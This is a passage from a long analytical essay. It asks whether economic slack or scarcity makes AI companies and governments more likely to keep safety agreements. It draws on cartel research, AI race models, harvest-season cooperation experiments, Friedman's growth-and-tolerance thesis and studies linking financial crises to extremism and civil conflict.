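Companies that secretly fix prices have a similar problem. They can't sue one that cheats, so each keeps to the deal only while it expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain by undercutting the others. Economists have studied hundreds of these cartels, which gives some evidence about what breaks such agreements.

Impatience seems to be one cause. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a study of international cartels, found that changes in firms' own discount rates significantly affected how long cartels lasted. Financial weakness in member firms was an important cause of break-up, while market interest rates had little effect. But *Price Fixing Hits Home*, which examines more than 500 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013, found more break-ups when real interest rates were high. Both studies fit the inference about companies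 short of cash, although their findings differ on whether economy-wide interest rates matter. Neither study covers cartels that were never caught, which may include a disproportionate share of the best-financed ones.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argue that agreements to keep prices high are hardest to sustain when demand is unusually high. In a simple example, two firms each earn 50 a year by keeping prices high. One could undercut the other slightly, take the whole market and earn almost 100, a gain of almost 50. A price war would then wipe out both firms' profits from the next year on. If each firm values a dollar 40% less for every year it has to wait, those lost profits are worth 75 today, which is more than the gain from cheating, so neither cheats.

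If demand doubles for a single year, cheating gains a firm 100, but the later years are no more valuable than before, so the punishment still costs it only 75. The firms can keep the agreement by settling on a lower price, at which cheating is less tempting. The equivalent for AI companies would be a looser limit on development at the peak of a boom, such as a two-month delay instead of six. As evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars that happened when demand was high, among railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s.

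Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, drop the assumption that firms can't predict next year's demand from this year's, because a growing economy usually keeps growing for a while. The gain from cheating is still largest at the peak, but the loss from a price war now depends on whether demand is rising or falling. Suppose the two firms earn 50 each this year, as before. If they expect profits to rise by 10% a year, a price war would cost each of them 97. If they expect profits to fall by 20% a year, it would cost each only 46, less than the 50 they could gain by cheating. Haltiwanger and Harrington conclude that agreements are hardest to sustain in recessions, when there is little future profit to protect.

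The two results are compatible. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997) treats Rotemberg and Saloner's surges as temporary shocks within longer periods of fast or slow growth. An agreement should then hold best when companies expect good years ahead and worst when they expect a good period to end soon. An AI company that expects a crash has a reason to take what it can beforehand, even if it still has plenty of money.

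Spare capacity matters too, because firms need it to retaliate. Fabra's *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* (2003) shows that Haltiwanger and Harrington's result reverses when capacity is tight enough. Firms that already sell everything they can make during a boom cannot flood the market to punish a firm that cheats, so agreements become harder to sustain in booms than in recessions. Knittel and Lepore find a similar reversal in prices when capacity is expensive to build.

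Compute is the closest thing AI companies have to factory capacity, and it is expensive to build. A company that has committed all its chips cannot respond to a rival's cheating by speeding up. Spare chips would make its threat to do so more believable, which would help sustain an agreement. But they would also let the company cheat more effectively, as Fabra notes of spare capacity in general.

The comparison with cartels doesn't hold if one AI company can gain a permanent lead. A cartel member that undercuts the others profits only until they respond with a price war. An AI company with a permanent lead might never face retaliation, and expected growth would then make cheating more attractive because the cheater would keep most of the gains.

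### Why a larger prize makes rivals hurry

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows how the prize for winning affects cooperation in a game between two countries. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, unless there is a catastrophe, which counts as 0. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a country that observes a moratorium has none. If two evenly matched countries both observe the moratorium, each can expect 1 − W/2. A country that broke it and was then certain to win could expect 0.85, so it would gain by cheating only if W were above 0.3. If cheating raised its chance of winning to just 75%, W would have to be above 0.45. Self-interest is therefore enough to keep both countries in the moratorium when the loser does nearly as well as the winner.

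Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. Two rivals decide when to deploy a powerful AI system, and whoever goes first takes most of the prize. Suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs 10, and the system is safe with 80% probability. Each rival then prefers going first to coming second once the prize is worth more than 12.5. The cost of a catastrophe doesn't affect this threshold, because both rivals suffer the catastrophe whichever side deploys. But if a catastrophe costs each side 200, going first has a negative expected payoff unless the prize is worth at least 62.5. When the prize is worth between 12.5 and 62.5, both sides therefore race to deploy even though each expects a loss on average.

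Giving the second mover a quarter of the prize would double Tan's first threshold, from 12.5 to 25. But in Tan's model, each side chooses between deploying first and letting its rival deploy, and they cannot both wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too, and greater danger makes pacing easier. Tan's result seems most relevant to the last weeks of a race, when neither side believes the other will stop.

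Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much of the labs' hurry comes from the prize. In the model, three labs divide their compute among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers during a "takeoff period", which runs from the automation of machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. As in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's scenario for development at full speed.

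| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers illustrate a scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates of real labs or of the real danger. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the racing labs would choose to spend half their compute on research.

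A lab in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × z,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage from arriving a month earlier, and z is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. An industry acting under a common rule would accept the delay for just 0.25%. It would count the danger to every lab, and would not care which of them won.

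In Gan's model, the contest's share of the extra danger depends on whether the contest is removed first or second. Removing it first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger that its own research creates, removing the contest afterwards closes 39% of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest matters in every version, but it is the main cause of racing only under a high estimate of the danger.

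Gan's formula also implies that a boom will intensify the race if it mostly increases the winner's advantage, but needn't if it makes every AI company more valuable. In the basic scenario, the prize is half of what the labs stand to gain, and they get the rest whoever wins. If only the prize doubles, its share rises to two-thirds, and the hazard reduction that a lab demands for a month's delay rises from 8.3% to about 10.8%. If everything doubles, the required reduction stays at 8.3%.

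A cash squeeze could be just as bad. Gan assumes a discount rate of 3% a year. If all three labs were short of cash and discounted at 40%, the same formula would give about 17.5%. This calculation extends Gan's model and relies on the same inference about cash and patience as before. It suggests that restraint is most likely when companies are secure and have little to gain from coming first, and neither a winner-take-all boom nor a crash provides both conditions.

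For more ordinary risks, a larger market can instead lead companies to invest more in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models companies that build products on another firm's language model and lose money whenever it makes a mistake, such as giving a customer bad legal advice. More sales mean more accidents, so each company gains more from preventing them. Under one plausible setting, quadrupling the market doubles the amount of safety data these companies want. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model. Those risks differ because a company bears only a small part of the harm from a global disaster, but much of the harm from its own chatbot's mistakes.

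Slack at a single lab does little to improve safety in Gan's model. If one lab cuts its research to the limit set by the common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. Gan finds that labs would also slow down if they all published their capability research immediately, because none could then get ahead. Real companies would probably publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they did publish.

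The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and leaves each lab with as much to gain from arriving first. Audits could still lead the labs to spend more on safety. If every lab raised safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, whereas the same spending under a common rule would reduce it to 4%. The labs would use part of the safety gain to go faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. They would also speed up if safety research became 25% more productive, so the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to only 66%, rather than to the 63% expected at an unchanged speed.

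## Experiments on scarcity, falling behind and cooperation

Race models describe what a developer would do if it calculated correctly, while experiments show what people do when they are short of money or when a rival pulls ahead. In many farming villages, most of the year's income arrives with a single harvest, so economists have had villagers play anonymous games for cash before and after it.

A harvest greatly increases slack without changing who the villagers are. It makes neighbours richer at the same time, so it changes how much people have more than how they rank. In a race, by contrast, a player can fall behind without getting poorer.

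### Before and after the harvest

The clearest evidence that slack helps comes from central Tanzania. In *Does Scarcity Reduce Cooperation?*, Agneman, Falco and colleagues (2020) gave 363 farmers 4,000 shillings each, about a day's minimum wage in agriculture. Each farmer could invest none, half or all of the money with an anonymous partner. The researchers tripled the investment, and the partner decided how to split the proceeds. Farmers who invested everything could expect to get back 5,931 shillings but risked getting nothing.

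Before the harvest, seven in ten households had gone short of food in the past month, and the farmers invested 2,802 shillings on average. After the harvest, three in ten had gone short, and the average investment was 259 shillings higher, a rise of 9%. Poorer farmers increased their investments the most. Among the 53 farmers who played in both seasons, the rise was 583 shillings, although practice may have contributed. Excluding the second games of these 53 farmers, the overall rise was 219 shillings and only marginally significant.

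This fits the trust channel, since a farmer with food in the house can better afford to lose a day's wage to a dishonest partner.

Slack made less difference in a game where cooperating always reduced a player's own earnings. In *The Effect of Financial Constraints on In-Group Bias*, Boonmanunt and Meier (2020) studied 568 rice farmers in northeastern Thailand, randomly assigning 24 villages to play before the harvest and 24 after it. Two farmers each received 40 baht and could either keep it or pass it to the other, in which case it doubled. If both passed the money on, each ended up with 80 baht, but each farmer earned more by keeping the 40, whatever the other did. Average monthly household income was 11,533 baht before the harvest and 42,442 after it, yet the share of farmers who passed the money on rose only from about 43% to 45%.

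Generosity hardly changed with the seasons either. The Thai farmers gave away about 35 baht out of 100 both before and after the harvest. *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms* (Bartoš, 2018) followed 207 Afghan farmers from the lean season of April 2013 to the post-harvest season that October. Bartoš asked 68 of them to split ten units of money with another villager, and they gave away 3.0 units on average in April and 3.2 in October.

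Honesty was just as stable among coffee farmers in Guatemala. In *The effects of scarcity on cheating and in-group favoritism*, Aksoy and Palma (2019) had the same villagers privately roll a die and report the result before the harvest, when no coffee money was coming in, and again during it. Higher numbers paid more, except that a six paid nothing. In both seasons, about 90% of the reports were of a three, four or five, according to AgriLife Today's *Cheater, cheater* (2019). Honest reporting would have produced 50%, so about four in five of the people who rolled a low-paying number must have lied.

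Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop used misdelivered letters to separate financial stress from character. Boonmanunt and Meier cite that study as finding that poverty does not affect how much people care about others. If that is right, money mainly changes what people can afford to do for others, and has less effect on what they want to do. For AI companies, this would support the affordability and trust channels more than the idea that comfort makes people nicer.

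Some evidence points the other way. Bartoš cites research by Fisman and colleagues, who found that Berkeley students were more selfish after the Great Recession. Students who enrolled in different years may differ in other ways, but the researchers also saw selfishness rise when they simulated a downturn in the laboratory.

### Outsiders and rule-breakers

An AI safety agreement would have to bind rivals, some of them in different countries, so how people treat outsiders may matter more than how they treat neighbours. Abundance may do little to improve their treatment of outsiders. Aksoy and Palma found that during the harvest, Guatemalan farmers lied to earn money for a fellow villager but not for a stranger from elsewhere. In the lean months, they lied equally for both. The pattern was the same when farmers had to give up money, rather than lie, to favour a fellow villager.

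The Thai results point the same way, but less clearly. In a second game, onlookers could spend up to 20 baht to punish a player, and each baht they spent took three from that player.

| | Before harvest | After harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers who cooperated with a fellow villager | 47% | 52% |
| Farmers who cooperated with an outsider | 39% | 38% |
| Average spent on punishing an uncooperative villager | 3.74 baht | 3.02 baht |
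| Average spent on punishing an uncooperative outsider | 4.36 baht | 5.34 baht |

Boonmanunt and Meier conclude that the farmers favoured their own village only after the harvest, because only then were the gaps between villagers and outsiders statistically significant. But the gaps did not grow significantly from one season to the next, so the change could be chance. Tanzania showed the opposite pattern, as food shortages seemed to reduce cooperation with outsiders slightly more than with fellow villagers, but that difference wasn't significant either. The best evidence that plenty encourages favouritism therefore comes from one isolated village in Guatemala, where the lies cost only the experimenters anything. This evidence is too limited to predict how a rich AI company would treat a foreign rival.

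Agreements also need people who will punish cheats even at a loss to themselves. In Bartoš's second game, one farmer again divided ten units with another, while a third farmer watched and held five units. The onlooker could pay one unit to take three from the divider, or two to take six. After the harvest, 94% of onlookers were willing to punish a divider who gave nothing, but in the lean season only 62% were. The smallest gift that onlookers would leave unpunished fell from an average of 3.0 units to 1.35.

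The onlookers' own poverty doesn't seem to explain the drop in punishment, which was similar whether or not their incomes had fallen. Bartoš suggests that in a hard season people can't easily tell a selfish neighbour from a needy one. He also found that punishment fell furthest in villages where more people had become involved in disputes, but with only ten villages he could not tell which explanation was right.

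A similar problem could arise if an AI company that was short of cash skipped a safety audit it had agreed to. The other companies might not know whether it was cheating or couldn't afford the audit, and might excuse it if they expected to need the same excuse later. But the Thai farmers spent about 4 baht on punishing uncooperative players in both seasons, so scarcity doesn't always weaken enforcement.

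### Scarcity that lasts

People who have lived with scarcity for decades may have learned different habits from farmers who know roughly when a lean season will end. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, studied 120 people from herding communities in southern Namibia. Half lived where the land produces 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and half where it produces less than 100. The difference comes from the soil, and people rarely move between the two areas, so selfish herders probably did not ruin their own pasture or gather on the poor land.

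The researchers gave each person 10 Namibian dollars and paired them anonymously. Each could pay one dollar to destroy five of their partner's dollars. The table shows how much both people end up with, listing the person's own money first.

| | Partner destroys nothing | Partner destroys five dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Person destroys nothing | 10 and 10 | 5 and 9 |
| Person destroys five dollars | 9 and 5 | 4 and 4 |

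Destroying the partner's money always costs a dollar, but it guarantees that a person won't finish behind. On the poor land 40% of people did it, compared with 23% on the better land. Many seem to have acted in self-defence, since 81% of those who expected their partner to destroy their money destroyed their partner's. But even among those who didn't expect this, 22% on the poor land and 7% on the better land destroyed their partner's money.

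The same people also played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Every dollar contributed paid 50 cents to each of the three members of the group, so the group gained but the contributor lost. People on the poor land contributed about the same share of their money (47%) as people on the better land (45%). All but one of the 38 people who had destroyed a partner's money contributed something. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when there is something to gain together, but harm each other when only their ranking is at stake.

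This is the most interesting result for AI because it suggests that scarcity makes people care more about relative position. A company that had been short of money for years might still join an agreement that saved everyone money, but resist one that let a rival stay ahead. The difference between the areas remained after the researchers accounted for the size of each person's herd, so personal poverty doesn't seem to explain it. The evidence is fairly thin, though, because the difference only just passed a one-sided statistical test and some other feature of the two areas could be responsible.

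Groups that played the destruction game first later contributed an average of 3.86 dollars to the common fund, while groups that started with the fund contributed 5.30. A short hostile game therefore reduced contributions by 27%, whereas living on poor pasture did not reduce them. If executives and officials respond the same way, treating AI development as a contest could damage later talks even if nobody's finances changed.

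Scarcity might also encourage cooperation, as the idea that crises spur people to act implies. Prediger and colleagues cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who argued that people sharing a resource must experience scarcity before they develop ways of cooperating. Experiments that deliberately create a shortage have had mixed results. In one that Prediger and colleagues cite, university students took less from a shared resource when it was scarce. In another, Colombian water users cooperated less after severe shortages.

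### An AI race played for money

None of these games involves a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between two kinds of development:

- Safe development moved the player forward one step and paid 1 point, or 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.
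- Unsafe development moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid 2.4 points, or 2 if the rival also chose Unsafe.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

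These rules make a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even with the maximum set at 90%, that one choice would carry only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player's expected payoff would be about 99 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected each player's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Their main conclusions are more tentative because they come from patterns the researchers looked for afterwards.

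The strongest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that means a chance of about 65%. The researchers warn that this is not a clean causal estimate, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

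The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant when the analysis included the player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a lead instead went with slightly more Unsafe play.

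The rules also gave losing players a reason to choose Unsafe. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe and collect 2 or 2.4 points a round, instead of 0.6 or 1, at no risk. That player might look afraid of falling behind when the choice was just more profitable. Outside the experiment, a company in second place could also cause a disaster.

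Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk of a setback but not players' wealth. Every player started with the same resources, and nobody could run out of money. Their experiment therefore provides evidence about rivalry and rank but not about slack. A better test would randomly give some players a cash reserve that they kept after a setback and, separately, randomly give some players a head start. If slack makes people careful, players with reserves should choose Safe more often than players without them, whether they are ahead or behind.

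Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race, along with versions for three to five players. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often overall could still respond very differently to a rival's move or to being behind. When the researchers checked whether the models understood the game, they found that a model could remember the rules well but lose track of the race or miscalculate the expected payoffs. Presenting the same game differently could also change a model's choices. These results may be useful to somebody who plans to let such models make strategic decisions, but they are poor evidence about how companies run by people behave.

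### From villages to boards and ministries

The farmers and herders were playing for roughly a day's pay, which is enough to take seriously but too little to threaten anyone's livelihood. Bartoš raised the stakes by half in some sessions and got much the same results, but even those stakes were far smaller than the billions involved in AI. The researchers also gave the players the money, and people may be freer with a windfall than with their savings. An AI company's reserves, by contrast, often come from investors who want a return.

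Hunger is a bigger obstacle to applying the Tanzanian result to AI companies. Agneman and colleagues found that the effect of the harvest was almost the same after they accounted for how short of money each farmer was, and they attribute the effect to food. The directors of an AI company that is short of cash still have enough to eat, so they may not feel the kind of pressure that made the farmers cautious. The company would still have financial reasons to refuse a risky agreement, though.

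Boards and ministries also decide differently from individuals. They take advice and argue for weeks, which might prevent the sort of spite some herders showed. But shareholders may punish a chief executive who falls behind a competitor, and voters may punish a minister who seems to let another country win, so rank could matter more to them than it did to the herders.

Most of the village games were also anonymous and played once, while AI companies know who their rivals are and deal with them for years. The online race is closer to their situation in this respect. Fernández Domingos and Han note that its players, like those in many earlier repeated-game experiments, tended to copy what the other side did last. This is probably the finding most likely to apply to companies and governments, and it doesn't depend on anyone being poor. If it does apply, a laboratory with plenty of money may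 still cut its safety testing soon after a rival does.

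## Growth, tolerance and conflict in the historical record

A minister who signs an AI agreement needs voters to accept it, whereas the players in these experiments answered only to themselves. Benjamin Friedman, an economist at Harvard, argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that societies become more tolerant, more generous and more attached to democracy when most of their members are getting richer, and that people turn against outsiders when incomes stall. If he is right, a long squeeze on household incomes could make it harder to agree on shared limits on AI, even if the AI companies had money to spare.

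### Friedman's two comparisons

In *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, a lecture that summarises his book, Friedman (2006) says that people judge their standard of living by comparing it with what they or their families had in the past and with what the people around them have now. Economists have plenty of evidence that people make both comparisons. Friedman adds that doing well on one makes people care less about the other. Only the comparison with the past can turn out well for everyone at once, because not everyone can live better than their neighbours. When living standards rise for most people, they should therefore worry less about rank and resist less when immigrants or minorities get ahead.

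Friedman calls this last step "simply an assumption", and the argument depends on it. Let p be a person's income divided by what their parents had, and r their income divided by the neighbours' average. Growth raises p. If satisfaction is √(p + r), moving from level with the neighbours to 20% above them adds 0.069 when p is 1 but only 0.057 when p is 2, so growth makes rivalry a little less attractive. If satisfaction is p × r instead, the same move adds 0.2 when p is 1 and 0.4 when p is 2, so growth would make people more eager to outdo each other. The Namibian herders on poor land, who more often destroyed a partner's money, fit the first version better. But they differed from the other herders in the quality of their pasture, and nobody compared how fast the two groups' incomes were growing.

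In Friedman's account, a country's generosity depends on the growth of income rather than its level. He would expect a rich country that stopped growing to lose its generosity as people got used to what they had. In growth theory, by contrast, a rich country should pay a lot for safety whether or not it is still growing.

The effect is also slow. In his Carnegie Council talk about the book, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), Friedman says people compare today with ten or fifteen years ago, or with a generation ago, and that the theory isn't about business cycles. South Korea's income per head grew from almost nothing to about a third of the American level in the quarter-century after the early 1960s. Its change from military dictatorship to democracy took about as long and lagged somewhat behind the growth. Like the generational change Inglehart describes, such a shift would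 probably come too late to affect the main decisions about AI.

### American episodes and the 1930s

Friedman's evidence is mostly historical, and American attitudes to immigrants are the clearest example. During the hard times of the 1880s and early 1890s, many Americans campaigned against immigrants. After the economy recovered, public opinion shifted towards welcoming and "Americanising" them, and public high schools spread partly for that purpose. After the Second World War, incomes grew strongly until 1973, and in the 1960s Congress scrapped immigration quotas that had favoured north-western Europeans. During the stagnation after 1973, Californians voted for Proposition 187, a 1994 measure against illegal immigrants, and campaigners in Florida and Texas tried to deny some benefits to legal immigrants too.

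Friedman calls the United States during the Great Depression the "outstanding exception" to this pattern. Americans knew they were not getting ahead, yet they elected a government that created the New Deal, a programme of relief, public works and economic reform. Friedman says that American society generally became more generous and tolerant during the 1930s. In Germany, by contrast, the Nazis' share of the vote rose from 18.3% in 1930 to more than 30% in both elections of 1932 and more than 40% in March 1933, according to *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015). Far-right parties also gained votes in Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland. An economic disaster seems to make radical change more likely without determining its direction, so these cases give little reason to hope that a slump would push governments towards AI safety.

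Reviewers thought Friedman had claimed too much. FEE, a free-market foundation, published a review accusing Friedman of contortions, such as treating the New Deal as the exception that proves the rule. Wilkinson, in a review also titled *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, admired the scholarship but complained of "theoretical fragility". A review in the *Journal of Markets & Morality*, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006), found only some of the evidence convincing.

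The choice of cases is a weakness. The online magazine spiked (2006) lists seven American periods since the Civil War that fit the theory, plus the Depression, which doesn't. If growth had nothing to do with tolerance and each period had an even chance of fitting, at least seven of the eight would fit only 3.5% of the time. But that calculation assumes that someone fixed the dates and classified the periods without knowing whether they would fit. The 1920s show how much judgement the classification takes. Friedman counts the decade as a time when most Americans were stagnating or falling behind, although most people remember it as a boom. Congress passed its most discriminatory immigration law in 1924, which fits the theory only if you judge the decade by how ordinary families fared rather than by the stock market.

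A questioner at the Carnegie Council raised another apparent counterexample, saying that hostility towards Muslims was intense in the Indian state of Gujarat despite fast growth and rising incomes, while the much poorer state of Bihar had no such problem. Friedman replied that nobody should expect economics to be the only influence. He also predicted that China would become more liberal and democratic "within our lifetimes" if it kept growing. Two decades later, China is far richer and still a one-party state. The prediction could still come true, but Friedman set no date by which it could be judged wrong.

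Causation could also run from politics to growth, so when tolerance and growth appear together, it is hard to tell which caused the other. A country that lets minorities and immigrants work where they are most useful should grow faster. One with a deadlocked parliament may recover slowly from a crisis, and Funke and colleagues cite several studies that link the two.

### Elections after a crash

Funke and colleagues tested a narrower claim on many more cases. They used results from 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014, although their figures for extreme parties begin in 1919. On average, far-right parties won about 6% of the vote in the five years before a banking crisis and about 10% in the five years after it. Far-left parties did not gain significantly. Even in wealthy Norway, the right-wing Progress Party rose from 3.7% of the vote in 1985 to 13% in 1989,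 two years after a financial crisis.

The next table gives the estimated growth in the far-right vote five years after a downturn began. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small.

| Type of downturn | All years | 1919–1938 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession with a banking crisis | 33 | 38 | 36 |
| Ordinary recession | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Deep recession without a banking crisis | 12 | 26 | 29 |

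Funke and colleagues conclude that banking crises have a political effect that other severe recessions lack. After 1950, their estimates for banking crises clearly differ from those for ordinary recessions. The difference from other deep recessions is less certain because it is no longer statistically significant by the fifth year. The post-war estimate for those recessions is 29 with a standard error of 25, so the true effect could easily be zero or as large as the estimate for banking crises.

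Banking crises may be worse because voters forgive a government for an oil shock but blame it for failing banks, especially if it then bails them out. An AI investment boom that ended in bank failures would therefore be more dangerous politically than a fall in share prices that spared the banks. Funke and colleagues did not count stock market crashes as crises, so their results don't show how voters would react to a fall in share prices alone.

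Banking crises also weaken governments. In the post-war data, governing parties' share of the vote was 4.4 percentage points lower after a crisis, and parliaments contained about one extra party. A prime minister with a shaky coalition would probably find it harder to pass a costly safety law. In deep recessions without a banking crisis, however, support for the government temporarily rose. A downturn might therefore make it easier for leaders to act if voters didn't blame anyone for it.

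Most of these effects disappear within ten years, which is a short time in the history of a democracy but could cover the whole AI transition. Support for the government falls furthest in the second year, and the far-right vote is near its highest in the fifth, so a crash can damage politics much faster than Friedman expects growth to improve it.

### Growth, jobs and trust

Brueckner and Gruener (2016), in *Growth and Extremism*, tried to separate the effect of growth on support for the extreme right from that of wealth. They used the European Union's twice-yearly Eurobarometer polls, which asked people in 16 countries how they would vote. The data cover 1970 to 2002, though some countries joined late. Brueckner and Gruener compared each country with its own average and allowed for events that affected all countries at once. When growth over the previous half-year was one percentage point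 lower, support for the extreme right was about 0.14 percentage points higher. A country's level of income made no detectable difference.

At that rate, a change from 3% growth to a 2% contraction would add 0.7 percentage points to the extreme right's support. That is a small change in absolute terms, but it is more than two-fifths of the average support of 1.6%. The paper's introduction gives a much larger effect of "up to one percentage point" for each point of growth, which fits only the eight less unequal countries. The relationship also held for growth averaged over five years, which is closer to the periods Friedman had in mind.

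To deal with reverse causation, Brueckner and Gruener looked at changes in growth caused by the world oil price. A price rise hurts a country more if it imports more of its oil, and a small European party has no influence over the price. Growth still reduced support for the extreme right in this test. In an article for the economics website VoxEU, Brueckner and Gruener said that their findings supported Friedman.

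But they also offer a different explanation, in which voters are calculating rather than resentful. An extreme party offers to take money from one group and share it among everyone else, but a voter who gains today could be in the next group to lose. Faster growth makes the offer less attractive because it raises the future income that this voter would be risking. This could explain why growth had no clear effect on the extreme left, whose target, the rich, is easier to predict. The explanation also matters for AI because it depends on the growth that voters expect. People who were confident AI would make them richer might turn away from extremists before any of the money arrived, while people who expected to lose their jobs might turn toward them.

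Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017), in *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, studied unemployment instead of output. Unemployment in the European Union rose from 7% in 2007 to 11% in 2013, but it rose far more in some regions than in others. Across more than 200 regions, each percentage-point rise in unemployment added 2 to 4 points to the vote share of anti-establishment parties, which include populist, Eurosceptic, far-left and far-right parties. Voters reacted to the rise in unemployment rather than its level, as they also did in Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union.

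Algan and colleagues based their causal estimate on the construction industry. Regions that depended heavily on building before 2008 had boomed, and then lost more jobs in the crash. The researchers admit that these regions could differ from others in other ways, but immigration and education don't seem to explain the result. The result is also a reason for caution about booms, because the regions that later turned against the political establishment were often the ones where the boom had created the most temporary work. Towns that now depend on building data centres could have the same problem when construction stops.

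Surveys from 24 countries show which kinds of trust fell after the crisis, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Average trust in | Before the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| The national parliament | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| The European Parliament | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| The United Nations | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Trust in both kinds of parliament fell more where unemployment rose more. Trust in other people barely responded, and VoxEU's summary of the research reports no link between unemployment and trust in the police or the UN. People in the worst-hit regions became only slightly more hostile to immigrants, mostly because of worries about the economy rather than culture.

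The crisis seems to have turned Europeans against politicians much more than against their neighbours. This is a problem for Friedman, whose theory is about how people treat each other. It also suggests that economic hardship during the AI transition would damage trust in the governments that have to negotiate and enforce an agreement more than people's willingness to cooperate with foreigners. But a distrustful public may elect leaders who oppose international agreements, even if voters' feelings about other countries haven't changed.

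Some researchers doubt that the economy is the main cause of populism. Inglehart and Pippa Norris argued in 2016 that populism was chiefly a cultural backlash against progressive values. Algan and colleagues reply that Inglehart and Norris treat distrust of institutions as a cause of populism, when the distrust was partly a result of the crisis. They also found that older people lost more trust than younger people, even though younger people had suffered more from unemployment, so losing a job can't be the whole explanation. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) describes economic and cultural concerns as deeply intertwined. On that view, an economic squeeze can help an anti-establishment party even if its supporters mostly talk about culture.

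### Bad harvests and valuable prizes

In poorer countries, an economic downturn may lead to violence. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. War also damages economies, so they used changes in rainfall, which war doesn't affect, to estimate the effect of growth on conflict. A five-percentage-point drop in growth increased the likelihood of civil conflict the following year by half, for example from 20% to 30%.

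In the NBER's *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War*, Miguel reports that the relationship is weaker where fewer people rely on rain to grow their crops. A drought in Malawi and a bad quarter in the American software industry are both economic shocks, but only the drought leaves millions of families without food.

Even the African result is disputed. In a 2011 comment on *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Ciccone objected to measuring rainfall by its change from the year before. Suppose rainfall goes from 100 to 130 and then back to 100. The third year counts as a 23% fall, although its rainfall was normal, so a war that year might have more to do with the unusually wet year before it. Ciccone argued that higher rainfall was associated with more conflict. A reply, *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*, attributed that finding to incorrect computer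 code and outdated conflict data. It would be unwise to rely on the original estimate to predict how a recession would affect relations between nuclear powers.

More money can also give people more to fight over. Suppose a farmer earns 10 in a season and would have to give that up to join a rebellion. The rebels have a 10% chance of seizing the government, and the farmer's share of its revenue would then be 80. Ignoring the danger, joining is worth 8 on average, so the farmer stays at home. A drought that cuts the farm's income to 7 makes rebellion worthwhile, as the link between poverty and violence would suggest. But so does an oil discovery that doubles the government's revenue and leaves farm incomes unchanged, because joining is now worth 16. If farm incomes also doubled, the farmer would again stay at home.

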